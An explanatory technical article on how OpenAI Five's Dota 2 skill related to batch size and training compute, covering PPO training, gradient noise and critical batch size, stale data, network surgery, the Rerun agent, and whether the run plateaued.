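# OpenAI Five: how skill grew with batch size and training compute

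## How OpenAI Five was trained and how its skill was measured

OpenAI Five was a program that the AI company OpenAI built to play the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error and actions that lead to reward become more likely. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, becoming the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport. Two days later, OpenAI (2019) announced the win and wrote that it had produced the bot "without hitting any fundamental performance limits" and that the improvement it had needed was scale. The technical paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), followed in December and reported that larger batches of data sped up training and that skill rose over ten months.

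These statements led to a popular claim that RL keeps improving with more computing power and that OpenAI Five showed this without reaching a plateau. Testing the claim against the numbers requires knowing what a batch was, what the compute figure includes and what the skill rating measures.

### The game and its limits

Dota 2 is played between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the opposing base. Heroes collect gold, buy items and grow stronger as the game goes on. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, so good play involves guessing what the opponents are doing out of sight.

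A Dota 2 game runs at 30 frames per second for about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so a game had about 20,000 timesteps, each consisting of one observation and one action. Chess games last roughly 80 moves and Go games 150. At each timestep, the program received about 16,000 values describing the game and chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. Dota 2 was an interesting test because of the length of its games, in which the benefit of an action may appear only thousands of timesteps later. When OpenAI introduced the system in June 2018, it wrote that RL researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long horizons to need fundamentally new methods (OpenAI, 2018).

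OpenAI Five played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules handled buying items, choosing which items to hold in reserve, improving abilities and moving the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes. At every timestep, the program received as data all the game information that a human has to click around the map to find. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, close to the roughly 250 milliseconds typical for humans.

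The hero limit is the most serious of these. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that a small hero pool made the game very different from top-level play, where teams draft from more than 100 heroes. The limit was also hard to lift, which small tests of early training did not predict. In those tests, Berner and colleagues found that a run with 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one with 17. But when OpenAI spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25 heroes, play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, and OpenAI reported that it was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI had not yet worked out why.

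### The training loop

The policy was a neural network that turned the program's observations so far into a probability for each possible action. Most of its parameters were in an LSTM, a layer that carries a memory from one timestep to the next. Five copies of the network, with identical parameters, each controlled one of the five heroes. Training started from random parameters and then repeated the following steps.

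1. Rollout machines, which are CPUs running the Dota 2 engine, play games by self-play, that is, against current and past copies of the same policy. In 80% of games the latest policy plays itself, and in the other 20% it plays an older one. The older opponents are there to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against anything else.
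2. A pool of GPUs runs the network forward to pick the actions in those games.
3. After every 256 timesteps, about 34 seconds of game time, the rollout machines send their data to a separate pool of optimizer GPUs.
4. Each optimizer GPU draws 120 samples of 16 consecutive timesteps and computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters so as to earn more reward. The system averages the gradients across all the GPUs and makes one update.
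5. After 32 updates the optimizers publish a new copy of the parameters, called a version, and the GPUs that pick actions fetch it. The paper counts training progress in versions.

Sending data in short pieces was important because a training game could take up to two hours. Early in the project, the rollout machines finished each game before sending anything, so the data was sometimes hours old when it reached the optimizers. Berner and colleagues found that the resulting gradients were often useless or destructive.

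The update in step 4 follows Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm from 2017. For each action taken, PPO estimates an advantage $A_t$: how much better things went than the network had predicted. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of that action under the network as it now stands, divided by its probability at the time of the game. PPO then adjusts the parameters to increase the average of

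$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon = 0.2$ for OpenAI Five. An action that went well becomes more likely, but once its probability has risen by 20% the formula gives no credit for raising it further. This stops any one batch of games from pulling the policy too far.

A reward given only for winning would arrive once in 20,000 timesteps, so OpenAI added smaller rewards and penalties for events that human players watch, such as gaining gold and experience, destroying towers, and losing a hero. It subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. In a small test without these smaller rewards and penalties, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed much more data.

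### What a larger batch costs

Batch size is the number of timesteps averaged into one update. With 120 samples of 16 timesteps on every GPU, it comes to

$$\text{batch size} = 120 \times 16 \times \text{number of optimizer GPUs},$$

or 2,949,120 timesteps with 1,536 GPUs. The 120 was as many samples as one GPU's memory could hold, so a larger batch had to mean more optimizer GPUs. Those GPUs then need more game data for each update. If the supply does not grow with them, they train on the same data repeatedly, and in the paper's tests using each sample even two or three times could halve the speed of learning. So when Berner and colleagues doubled the batch they also doubled the machines that ran the games and the GPUs that chose the actions. Their settings for three kinds of run show the pattern; Rerun is a second agent that OpenAI trained from scratch after the match.

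| | Small test runs | Rerun | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (timesteps) | 122,880 | 983,040 | 983,040 to 3,145,728 |
| Optimizer GPUs | 64 | 512 | 480 to 1,536 |
| GPUs choosing actions | 64 | 512 | 500 to 1,440 |
| CPUs running games | 6,400 | 51,200 | 80,000 to 172,800 |

The value in every row is exactly eight times as large for Rerun as for the small runs, so the paper's batch-size experiment tests how much time extra hardware saves.

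OpenAI Five's batch size varied between about 1 and 3 million timesteps, partly because the number of available machines kept changing. The network grew from 43 million parameters in June 2018 to 159 million at the end. Nearly all of that growth came in August 2018, when OpenAI doubled the width of the LSTM by "surgery", its term for changing a trained network without losing the network's skill. Training ran for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and reversals. OpenAI estimated that the system had gathered about 45,000 years of Dota experience by the time of the match, or 250 years per day of training.

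Berner and colleagues measured total compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit from OpenAI's (2018) post on the growth of AI training runs. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) operations per second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. They split the run into segments between major changes, multiplied the number of updates in each segment by the number of GPUs and by the operations per GPU per update, and added up the results. The total by the match with OG was 770±50 petaflop/s-days, or about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The figure in the April announcement was 800 petaflop/s-days.

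This figure covers only the optimizer GPUs, which made up roughly 30% of the cost in dollars. The GPUs choosing actions took another 30%, the CPUs running the games 30%, and everything else, including the machines that measured skill, about 10%. The figure also omits side experiments and any compute OpenAI used before it last restarted training from scratch, and the paper advises taking it "with a large grain of salt". 770 is therefore much too low as an estimate of the total compute used to produce a champion-level Dota agent. Optimization compute is more useful as a horizontal axis for comparing earlier and later points in the same run. Even that comparison is imprecise, because the optimizers used each sample between 0.8 and 2.7 times on average, so the same amount of optimization compute did not always correspond to the same amount of new play.

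### The TrueSkill rating

Matches against professionals were rare, and the team wanted a measurement every few hours. It used TrueSkill, a rating system for online games that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, presented as a generalisation of the Elo ratings used in chess. Both systems assume that a player's performance varies from game to game around a fixed skill $s$, following a bell curve, and that the better performance on the day wins. Leaving draws aside, player 1 beats player 2 with probability

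$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the spread of performances and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the skills are equal. Only the gap between the two ratings matters. On OpenAI's scale a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins 80% of games.

Berner and colleagues first rated 83 reference agents by having them play one another many times. Most were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and agents from smaller experiments filled in the lower ratings. The weakest agent played at random and was rated 0. A bot that the team had written by hand, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG had the highest rating, 254. To rate a new version, a dedicated set of computers played it against reference agents within 10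 points of its own level and recorded a rating after 750 games, which took about two hours.

The rating works well for ordering versions of one agent. Luck in 750 games shifts a rating by perhaps half a point, and four small training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so a gap of 8 points between two versions reflects a real difference in skill. The size of a gap is harder to interpret, because points measure the odds of winning and not how difficult the improvement was. OpenAI Five's rating rose quickly to 200 early in training, and its developers suspect this is because learning to beat bad players consistently is easy.

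Comparisons across many months are also biased. All the rating games used the final version of Dota 2, with the final set of items and actions. Older agents had trained on older rules, so they played at a disadvantage, which explains some of the rise in the curve.

The deeper limitation is the choice of opponents. The upper part of the pool consists of earlier versions of OpenAI Five, so a high rating shows that an agent beats related agents. A weakness they all share doesn't lower any of their ratings. Ranking agents by a single number also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This can fail in games with hidden information, where strategies may beat one another in a circle. The pool never included humans, so only games against people could show whether a rating of 254 amounts to world-class play.

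### Results against people

In early August 2018 OpenAI Five won two games out of three against strong players, most of them former professionals. According to OpenAI (2018), it lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the annual world championship, one to the professional team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese stars. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* described both human teams trapping the bots in situations they did not know how to escape. The rules had also changed on 18 August, four days before the first of these two games. Until then, each hero had trained with its own invulnerable courier, whereas normal Dota gives the team a single courier that opponents can kill. OpenAI did not blame the change for the losses and thought the system needed more training and bug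 fixes.

OpenAI Five won every game in the paper's list of major matches from October 2018 onward. It won ten private games against three professional teams, then beat OG 2–0 in San Francisco, which The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) called a comfortable win. An evenly matched team would win both games one time in four, so the twelve straight wins over professionals are much stronger evidence of skill than the OG match alone. They still do not calibrate the TrueSkill scale, because the opponents, the rules and the version of Dota 2 all changed between matches.

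From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone on the internet play against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. (The total of 42,729 games in GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* includes cooperative games, with humans and bots on the same team.) The humans abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI Five won, sometimes right after hero selection. Excluding those games, it won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.0%.

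Twenty-nine teams beat the bots at least once, and one team accounted for ten of the 42 losses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reported that this team's players spread out over the map and avoided fights, used invisibility to escape after attacking buildings, and bought items for quickly destroying the ancient, which the bots were slow to defend. A repeatable weakness like this can persist through thousands of games of self-play without lowering the rating. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought the bots could still learn to deal with invisibility, but that no amount of training would fix the scripted parts.

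## Larger batches and the speed of training

The batch-size experiment is the most direct evidence in the OpenAI Five paper of how extra hardware affects training. OpenAI changed the number of machines, kept the other settings fixed and recorded how quickly each run improved. Larger batches made training faster, but reaching a given level of skill took more total compute.

### Speedup in versions, time and compute

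Berner and colleagues defined the speedup of a run at a skill level $T$ in versions, each of which covers 32 updates:

$$\text{speedup}(T) = \frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to first reach TrueSkill } T}{\text{versions the run needs to first reach TrueSkill } T}.$$

A speedup of 2 therefore means half as many updates. It also halves the training time if each update takes as long as before. In the batch-size experiment, the number of versions should be a fair guide to training time, because OpenAI added machines in proportion to the batch. In other experiments it can be a poor guide. For example, OpenAI compared its usual system with one whose optimizers waited for games played by the newest parameters. Skill rose about equally fast per version in both runs, but the usual system reached TrueSkill 150 nearly three times as fast in clock time.

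Compute is different again. If the batch is $k$ times larger, each version takes about $k$ times as much compute, so

$$\frac{\text{compute of the larger run}}{\text{compute of the baseline}} = \frac{k}{\text{speedup}}.$$

Speedup is linear when it equals $k$. The larger run then uses no more total compute than the baseline, because the developer runs "twice as many chips for half as long", in the words of OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018). When speedup is less than $k$, it is sublinear, and the larger run needs more compute than the baseline to reach the same skill.

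### The batch-size experiment

Full-size runs were too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI used small runs covering about a week of early training. The baseline run used a batch size of 122,880 timesteps. OpenAI compared how many versions each run took to reach TrueSkill ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175.

OpenAI could not afford to repeat every run, so it estimated the error from the roughly 2-point spread among four identical baseline runs. It counted the versions each run took to reach 2 points below and 2 points above a threshold, and used the difference as the uncertainty in the speedup.

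Larger batches sped up training throughout the range OpenAI tested, up to millions of observations. A batch of 983,040 timesteps, eight times the baseline, reached TrueSkill 175 about 2.5 times as fast. Over three doublings, that means each doubling of the hardware made training about $2.5^{1/3} \approx 1.36$ times as fast on average, compared with twice as fast under linear speedup. Reaching the same skill took $8/2.5 = 3.2$ times as much compute.

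Berner and colleagues applied this figure to Rerun, the second agent, which used the larger batch and reached superhuman play in two months. They estimated that the baseline batch would have taken five months. Rerun used 512 optimizer GPUs for two months, or 1,024 GPU-months, while the baseline would have used 64 for five months, or 320 GPU-months. By this estimate, the larger batch saved three months but used about 700 more GPU-months, not counting the machines that played the games.

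The estimate assumes a speedup of 2.5 throughout the run. Berner and colleagues suspected that the true saving was greater, because the speedup was larger at TrueSkill 175 than at lower ratings. But Rerun had reached 210 by its 13th day, so it passed 175 within the first two weeks of its two-month run. The researchers call the results "inconclusive" on whether large batches give linear speedup for most of training.

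The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, is another source of doubt. A larger batch gives a more reliable gradient and can usually support larger steps, but OpenAI kept the rate at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for every batch size because tuning it separately would have been too expensive. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when they doubled the batch for language models and raised the learning rate to match, the number of updates needed fell to between 0.50 and 0.67 of the original. With a fixed rate, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.83. OpenAI's average speedup of 1.36 per doubling corresponds to 0.74.

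That similarity may be a coincidence, since the tasks are so different. The bias could even be in the opposite direction, because Rerun also started at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, which may have suited large batches better than small ones.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

Berner and colleagues had hoped for linear speedup early in training because of a theory that OpenAI had published a year earlier in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), written with its Dota team. In this theory, the true gradient $G$ is an average over all the data that the system could encounter. A batch of $B$ examples estimates $G$ with a random error whose variance is proportional to $1/B$. Doubling a tiny batch makes each update much more useful, because the error dominates. When the batch is already huge, two random batches give almost the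 same gradient, so doubling it wastes most of the extra compute.

To find where the change happens, McCandlish and colleagues calculated the expected change in the loss, the quantity that training reduces, after a step of size $\epsilon$:

$$-\epsilon |G|^2 + \frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\left(G^{\top} H G + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right).$$

Here $H$ describes the curvature of the loss and $\Sigma$ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the penalty for overshooting, which noise makes worse. With the best choice of $\epsilon$, one update reduces the loss by

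$$\frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{\top} H G}.$$

$B_{\text{noise}}$ is the gradient noise scale. For batches much smaller than this, progress per update is proportional to $B$, so the speedup is linear. At $B = B_{\text{noise}}$, an update makes half the largest possible improvement. Because $H$ takes a lot of compute to calculate, McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simpler version, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/|G|^2$, which measures the noise in the gradient relative to its size.

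Adding up the updates over a whole run gives a trade-off between the number of updates $S$ and the number of examples $E$ needed to reach a given skill:

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right), \qquad E = E_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}}\right).$$

$S_{\min}$ is the number of updates that a run would need with an unlimited batch, and $E_{\min}$ is the number of examples it would need with a very small one. Their ratio, $B_{\text{crit}} = E_{\min}/S_{\min}$, is the critical batch size. A run at this batch size needs $2S_{\min}$ updates and $2E_{\min}$ examples. Doubling the batch from there cuts the number of updates by 25% but uses 50% more examples.

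McCandlish and colleagues tested this with full training runs at many batch sizes, tuning the learning rate for each. The tasks ranged from recognising handwritten digits to playing Atari games and a one-on-one version of Dota. The trade-off formula fitted most of the results well. The noise scale was less accurate, predicting the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) later found that in language models the noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude.

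The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during training. One reason is that $G$ shrinks as the network improves while the noise stays about the same. OpenAI's more intuitive explanation was that a network first learns obvious features, which a few examples are enough to show, and later learns finer points that require more varied data. McCandlish and colleagues also expected larger noise scales in RL tasks with rare rewards or long horizons, and Dota has very long horizons.

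In one-on-one Dota, the researchers measured a critical batch size of about 50,000 observations at the start of training and an average of 3 million over the run. They lacked the resources to measure it for the five-player game, so they measured only the noise scale, which was 100,000 at the start and averaged 24 million. The paper also lists a critical batch size of more than 8 million for the five-player game, but this lower bound is just the batch size the Dota team was using, so it isn't evidence that batches of 8 million were efficient.

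### What a speedup of 2.5 implies

The formula for $S$ can turn the speedup of 2.5 into a rough critical batch size. The following two-point calculation is only an illustration and appears in neither paper. Solving

$$\frac{1 + B_{\text{crit}}/122{,}880}{1 + B_{\text{crit}}/983{,}040} = 2.5$$

gives $B_{\text{crit}} \approx 270{,}000$ timesteps for training up to TrueSkill 175. The formula then implies the following returns.

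| Batch size (timesteps) | Speedup over baseline | Gain from the last doubling | Compute relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122,880 | 1.00 | – | 1.0 |
| 245,760 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.3 |
| 491,520 | 2.06 | 1.35 | 1.9 |
| 983,040 | 2.50 | 1.21 | 3.2 |
| 1,966,080 | 2.80 | 1.12 | 5.7 |

On this curve, the first doubling of the batch size speeds up training by much more than the average factor of 1.36, and the third by much less. Even an unlimited batch would give a speedup of only 3.18. The speedup of 2.50 is the only measurement in the table, which is not enough to test the shape of the curve. The estimate of $B_{\text{crit}}$ is also sensitive to error in that measurement. If the speedup were 3, $B_{\text{crit}}$ would be about 390,000.

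Still, a critical batch size of 270,000 is plausible for early training, since it lies between the noise scale of 100,000 at the start and the average of 24 million. The comparison is loose because the noise scale is measured in observations, and each of OpenAI Five's timesteps includes observations for five heroes. If the critical batch size later rose to 3 million, the average in one-on-one Dota, the same eightfold increase in batch size would speed up training about 6.3 times and use only 1.3 times the baseline's compute. The theory therefore supports the suspicion that large batches paid off better later in training, but OpenAI did not test this in the five-player game.

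### Stale and reused data

The theory assumes that the examples in a batch are drawn independently from the same distribution. An RL system has to produce its own examples, so whether this assumption holds depends partly on the hardware. OpenAI's tests at the baseline scale showed that using somewhat old or repeated data could slow learning severely. OpenAI had expected such data to do little harm because its batches were so large and its learning rate so small.

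Berner and colleagues defined staleness as the number of versions between the parameters that produced the data and the parameters the optimizers are updating. To test its effect, they made the rollout machines hold data in a queue before sending it. Adding about 8 versions of staleness slowed learning markedly, although 8 versions is only 256 updates, or a few minutes in a run of many months. In the final system, they aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1 by fetching new parameters about once a minute.

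Removing staleness completely meant leaving machines idle, so the run that waited for fresh games took much longer by the clock. Berner and colleagues suggested looking for training methods that tolerate older data. *GAC* (2026) presents one for language models, with a correction for stale data that OpenAI Five lacked. With a staleness of 16, a model trained this way averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, against 53.8% for one trained on fresh data. Other methods for handling stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

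Sample reuse is the rate at which the optimizers consume data divided by the rate at which new data arrives. OpenAI varied it by changing the number of machines that produced games while keeping the optimizers the same. A reuse of 2 or 3 could halve the speed of learning. The worst result came from a run with an eighth of the usual game machines but the same number of optimizer GPUs and the same batch size as the baseline. Reuse rose to about 6.3, and the run stalled below TrueSkill 75, compared with 105 for OpenAI's hand-written bot. Part of the damage may have come from running fewer games at once, which made the data less varied.

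Doubling the number of game machines lowered average reuse to 0.57. This run did slightly better than the baseline, even though the optimizers never used much of the data, because they drew samples at random and lower reuse meant fewer repeats. With an average reuse of 1, random drawing leaves about 37% of samples unused and picks about 26% at least twice. At 0.57, it picks only about 11% at least twice. The improvement was small for the added cost, since game machines and the GPUs used to choose actions made up about 60% of the cost of training OpenAI Five.

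Gradient noise helps explain why fresh data mattered so much. A larger batch averages out random errors, but a repeated sample adds the same error again. Stale data comes from games played by an older policy, so it can make the gradient wrong in a consistent direction, and averaging over more stale data does not remove that error.

The tests show that compute spent on optimizers is of little use without enough new games. Berner and colleagues concluded that in early training "high quality data matters even more than compute consumed", though the contrast is a little misleading because fresh data also takes compute to produce. OpenAI did not try doubling the optimizers alone. Its other results suggest that the larger batch would have sped up learning by a factor of perhaps 1.36, but that using each sample twice could have cut the speed by up to half, so training might well have become slower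 overall.

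## Ten months of rising skill and the claim of no plateau

The batch-size runs covered only early training. The claim that skill kept rising without a plateau is mainly about the full run, which started from random play on 30 June 2018 and ended on 22 April 2019, nine days after OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

### The claim

In its announcement after the match, OpenAI attributed the difference between the losses at The International in August 2018 and the wins in April to "8x more training compute". The company was already using most of the project's compute on a single run, so it could increase the total only by training for longer. The remark about not hitting any "fundamental performance limits" comes from the same post, and meant that OpenAI had reached its goal before running into a limit. OpenAI published the post a month before it began training Rerun, the agent that later overtook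 OpenAI Five.

Greg Brockman made a stronger claim in 2025, when he told John Collison, host of the podcast Cheeky Pint, that the gains from adding compute never petered out. He said the Dota 2 project began with 16 processor cores, that the team seemed to double the number every week, and that each doubling brought "2x performance". He had wondered where the gains would end, but said that they "just never did".

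This recollection is about the first weeks of the project, not the ten-month run. Thirteen weekly doublings would turn 16 cores into about 131,000, and the full run never used more than about 173,000 CPUs to play its games, so the pattern can't have lasted much longer than three months. Brockman also didn't define performance. If he meant training speed, a doubling is plausible at such a small scale, where the gradient is so noisy that extra data helps a lot. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes similarly fast progress, though by an earlier, different system playing the smaller one-on-one game. That bot went from barely matching a high-ranked player to beating top professionals in a month and then continued to improve.

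### The skill curve

The best evidence on the full run is a graph of OpenAI Five's TrueSkill rating against optimization compute. The rating rises quickly to about 200, then climbs slowly to 254, the rating of the version that beat OG.

The run progressed unevenly over its ten months. By 20 December 2018 it had produced about 203,000 of the 220,000 versions it would have by 5 April 2019, and had used roughly 600 of the 770 petaflop/s-days it would use before the match.

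The curve gets steeper at around 600 petaflop/s-days, and Berner and colleagues believe this is partly because they rated every version under the final rules. On 14 December they gave the network control of buyback, which lets a player spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately. Six days later they moved to Dota 2 version 7.20, which changed the map and added items. Later versions had trained under rules much closer to the final ones, so their ratings would have jumped even if learning had continued at the same rate.

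In the April announcement's most striking result, the version that played OG won 99.9% of its games against the version that played at The International, a gap of about 30 TrueSkill points. The same bias affects this result, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Some of the gap must reflect unfamiliar rules, and there is no way to tell how much. The improvement was still real, since OpenAI Five also went from losing to professionals to beating them.

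### How surgery kept the run going

OpenAI changed the game or the network about once every two weeks, and restarting training each time would have been too slow. For example, it moved to version 7.21d of Dota 2 eight days before the match with OG.

The simplest case of surgery is adding units to a layer. Suppose that part of the network turns an input $x$ into intermediate values $y$, and then turns those into an output $z$:

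$$y = W_1x + B_1, \qquad z = W_2y + B_2.$$

To make $y$ longer, Berner and colleagues extended the arrays of parameters as follows, where each $R$ is a block of random numbers:

$$\hat W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat B_1 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The old entries of $y$ stay the same. The new entries have random values, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so $\hat z = W_2y + 0 + B_2 = z$ and the network plays exactly as before. Further training can change the zeros wherever the new units are useful. The random numbers are important because units that start out identical would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another.

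This trick did not work for doubling the LSTM, because an LSTM feeds its output back into itself at the next timestep. OpenAI instead gave the new parameters small random values, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agent's TrueSkill. New observations were easier to add, since the network could start by giving them zero weight.

Changes to the rules or available actions could not preserve play exactly, so OpenAI tried to phase them in by slowly raising the share of training games that used them from zero to 100%. It skipped this step when it first gave the network control of buyback. The network used buyback less well than the hand-written script had, its whole strategy began adapting to games in which both teams misused it, and skill dropped significantly.

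Surgery also left obsolete parameters in the network, because OpenAI's methods could not easily remove them. One set of 128 came from an abandoned experiment. A team member found by accident that setting them all to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against its unaltered self. The researchers think training missed this improvement because the change won more games but left the total from smaller rewards, such as those for gold and towers, about the same. Random changes to the same parameters always made play worse, and the researchers could not explain why zero was special.

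### Rerun

Rerun used the final network and rules throughout. It was meant to show how much time surgery had saved and whether the final code could reproduce the result.

Rerun began on 18 May 2019. The paper gives its end date as both 12 June and 12 July. July must be right, because Berner and colleagues describe two months of training and list a change of settings on day 42, which was 29 June. Over its 55 days of training, Rerun used 150±5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used by the match with OG. By the end, Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five.

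Rerun matched OpenAI Five's rating of 254 much earlier, probably on about day 39, since it was rated 245 on day 33 and 258 on day 42. If its rate of compute use was steady, it had by then used roughly 110 petaflop/s-days, or a seventh of OpenAI Five's total.

OpenAI stopped the run because it had learned whether the result could be reproduced. The researchers expected further improvement because the rating was still rising and they had not finished their planned changes to the settings.

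Surgery was still a reasonable choice, because OpenAI could not have trained Rerun in June 2018. The final design came out of what it learned during the long run. Restarting after each of twenty major changes, at two months each, would have taken 40 months. Berner and colleagues offer this as a naive comparison and note that they would probably have made fewer changes. Surgery also meant that they always had a strong agent for testing features that matter only at a high level of play, such as rare items.

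### Stalls, slower gains and a ceiling

Whether OpenAI Five reached a plateau depends on whether "plateau" means a temporary stall, gains that shrink as training continues, or a level that a run cannot get past.

There were certainly stalls. Berner and colleagues write that they changed the training settings during the run "by looking for improvement plateaus". One such setting was the horizon, which controls how far into the future rewards count. They defined it as

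$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma},$$

where $T$ is the 0.133 seconds of game time in a timestep and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each timestep of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9993$, the horizon is about three minutes. When the researchers took a skilled agent trained with that horizon and continued its training with longer ones, it improved more, up to the longest horizons they tried, of 6 to 12 minutes. The extra benefit became smaller as the horizon grew.

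In the last days before The International, the team adjusted the learning rate so frantically that its members later called this kind of search "designing skyscrapers". They concluded that intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose settings. When progress stalled or the team feared it was too slow, OpenAI relied on changes to the training setup as well as compute.

More training could make an agent worse. While reproducing the result for Rerun, OpenAI found that an item called Divine Rapier could set off a feedback loop that lowered skill. The item drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. As the agents started using it, their rewards and TrueSkill declined. When OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, skill continued to rise. The long run had not shown this problem, perhaps because OpenAI added the item only after making the five heroes share all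 their rewards equally.

Gains also became much smaller. Rerun is better for measuring this because its rules and network did not change. The rates below are calculated from the published ratings, which were taken when OpenAI began each change of settings.

| Days | TrueSkill | Points per day | Points per 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–13 | 0 to 210 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| 13–20 | 210 to 232 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
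| 20–33 | 232 to 245 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 33–42 | 245 to 258 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Rerun's daily gain in points from day 20 to day 33 was one-sixteenth of what it had been in the first two weeks. It then recovered slightly, possibly because of the new settings. But a small gain in points can still be a large gain in strength. Rerun gained 13 points between days 33 and 42, enough for the later version to beat the earlier one in about 90% of games. Its final 98% win rate against OpenAI Five corresponds to a lead of about 20 points, which suggests that it was still gaining more than a point a day in its last two weeks.

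The choice of training opponents also suggested that progress was slowing. When the agent played past versions of itself, the system chose version $i$ with probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$, where $q_i$ is a quality score. Each time the agent beat that version, the score fell by $0.01/(Np_i)$, where $N$ is the number of past versions, so the system gradually stopped choosing opponents that had become too easy. Early in training, it soon stopped choosing old versions. Later, it chose from many more of them, which Berner and colleagues took as a sign that skill was rising more slowly.

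The researchers write that OpenAI Five "ultimately plateaued at a weaker skill level" than Rerun reached, which contradicts the popular claim that the run had no plateau. It is compatible with the April announcement if "fundamental" refers to the limits of the method. Rerun used the same algorithm and went further, so the plateau was specific to the original run, with its history of changes and leftover parts.

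It is less clear how firm that ceiling was. OpenAI trained on the last major version of the game for only 17 days before switching the system off, so it never tested a long stretch of undisturbed training. The researchers also didn't establish why the run fell short. Surgery is an obvious possible cause, but OpenAI Five also went through many experimental settings that Rerun avoided. The researchers leave for future work the problem of how to continue long runs without harming final performance.

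### From more compute to more skill

The argument that compute made OpenAI Five a champion, and would have made it better still, has four premises:

1. OpenAI Five became much stronger between August 2018 and April 2019.
2. Its total training compute grew about eightfold over the same period.
3. The additional compute caused most of the improvement.
4. Still more compute would have brought further improvement.

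The matches against professionals and the compute records support the claims about what happened. The causal claim is harder to defend because so much else changed. OpenAI doubled the LSTM on 26 August, days after The International, making the whole network about 3.6 times as large. It later added heroes, items, observations and actions, and changed settings such as the horizon and the learning rate.

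The eightfold increase in compute includes some of these changes. The run had produced about 88,000 versions by The International and 220,000 by early April, so the number of updates grew only about 2.5 times. According to OpenAI, experience grew from about 10,000 years of play to 45,000, or 4.5 times. The rest of the increase came from using more compute per year of play, which seems to be mostly because the network was larger. OpenAI therefore did more than train for longer, and a bigger network might have played better even with the same amount of experience.

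Rerun strengthens the objection. It trained with 150 petaflop/s-days and won almost every game against OpenAI Five, which trained with 770, so total compute did not determine skill. Rerun also improved faster relative to its compute. Between days 20 and 42, it gained 26 points while slightly more than doubling its total training. OpenAI Five gained about 30 points over the August version from eight times the compute, and the rating bias inflates that figure. Much of the long run's compute must have gone into adapting to new rules, trying out settings and other things besides efficient learning.

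A defender of the compute explanation could argue that Rerun needed less compute because the long run had already worked out its design. Berner and colleagues write that Rerun would have been impossible without the lessons of OpenAI Five. Rerun also kept improving with more training although its network and rules stayed the same. The batch-size experiment, which found a speedup of about 2.5, varied only scale.

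This answer is partly right. Rerun is good evidence that continued training can raise skill well past the level of the world champions when the network and the game stay fixed. The changes to its settings may explain some of the later gains, but probably not all of them. The batch-size experiment shows that more hardware sped up early learning, but it did not measure how good a run could eventually become, so runs with small and large batches might all have levelled off at the same rating.

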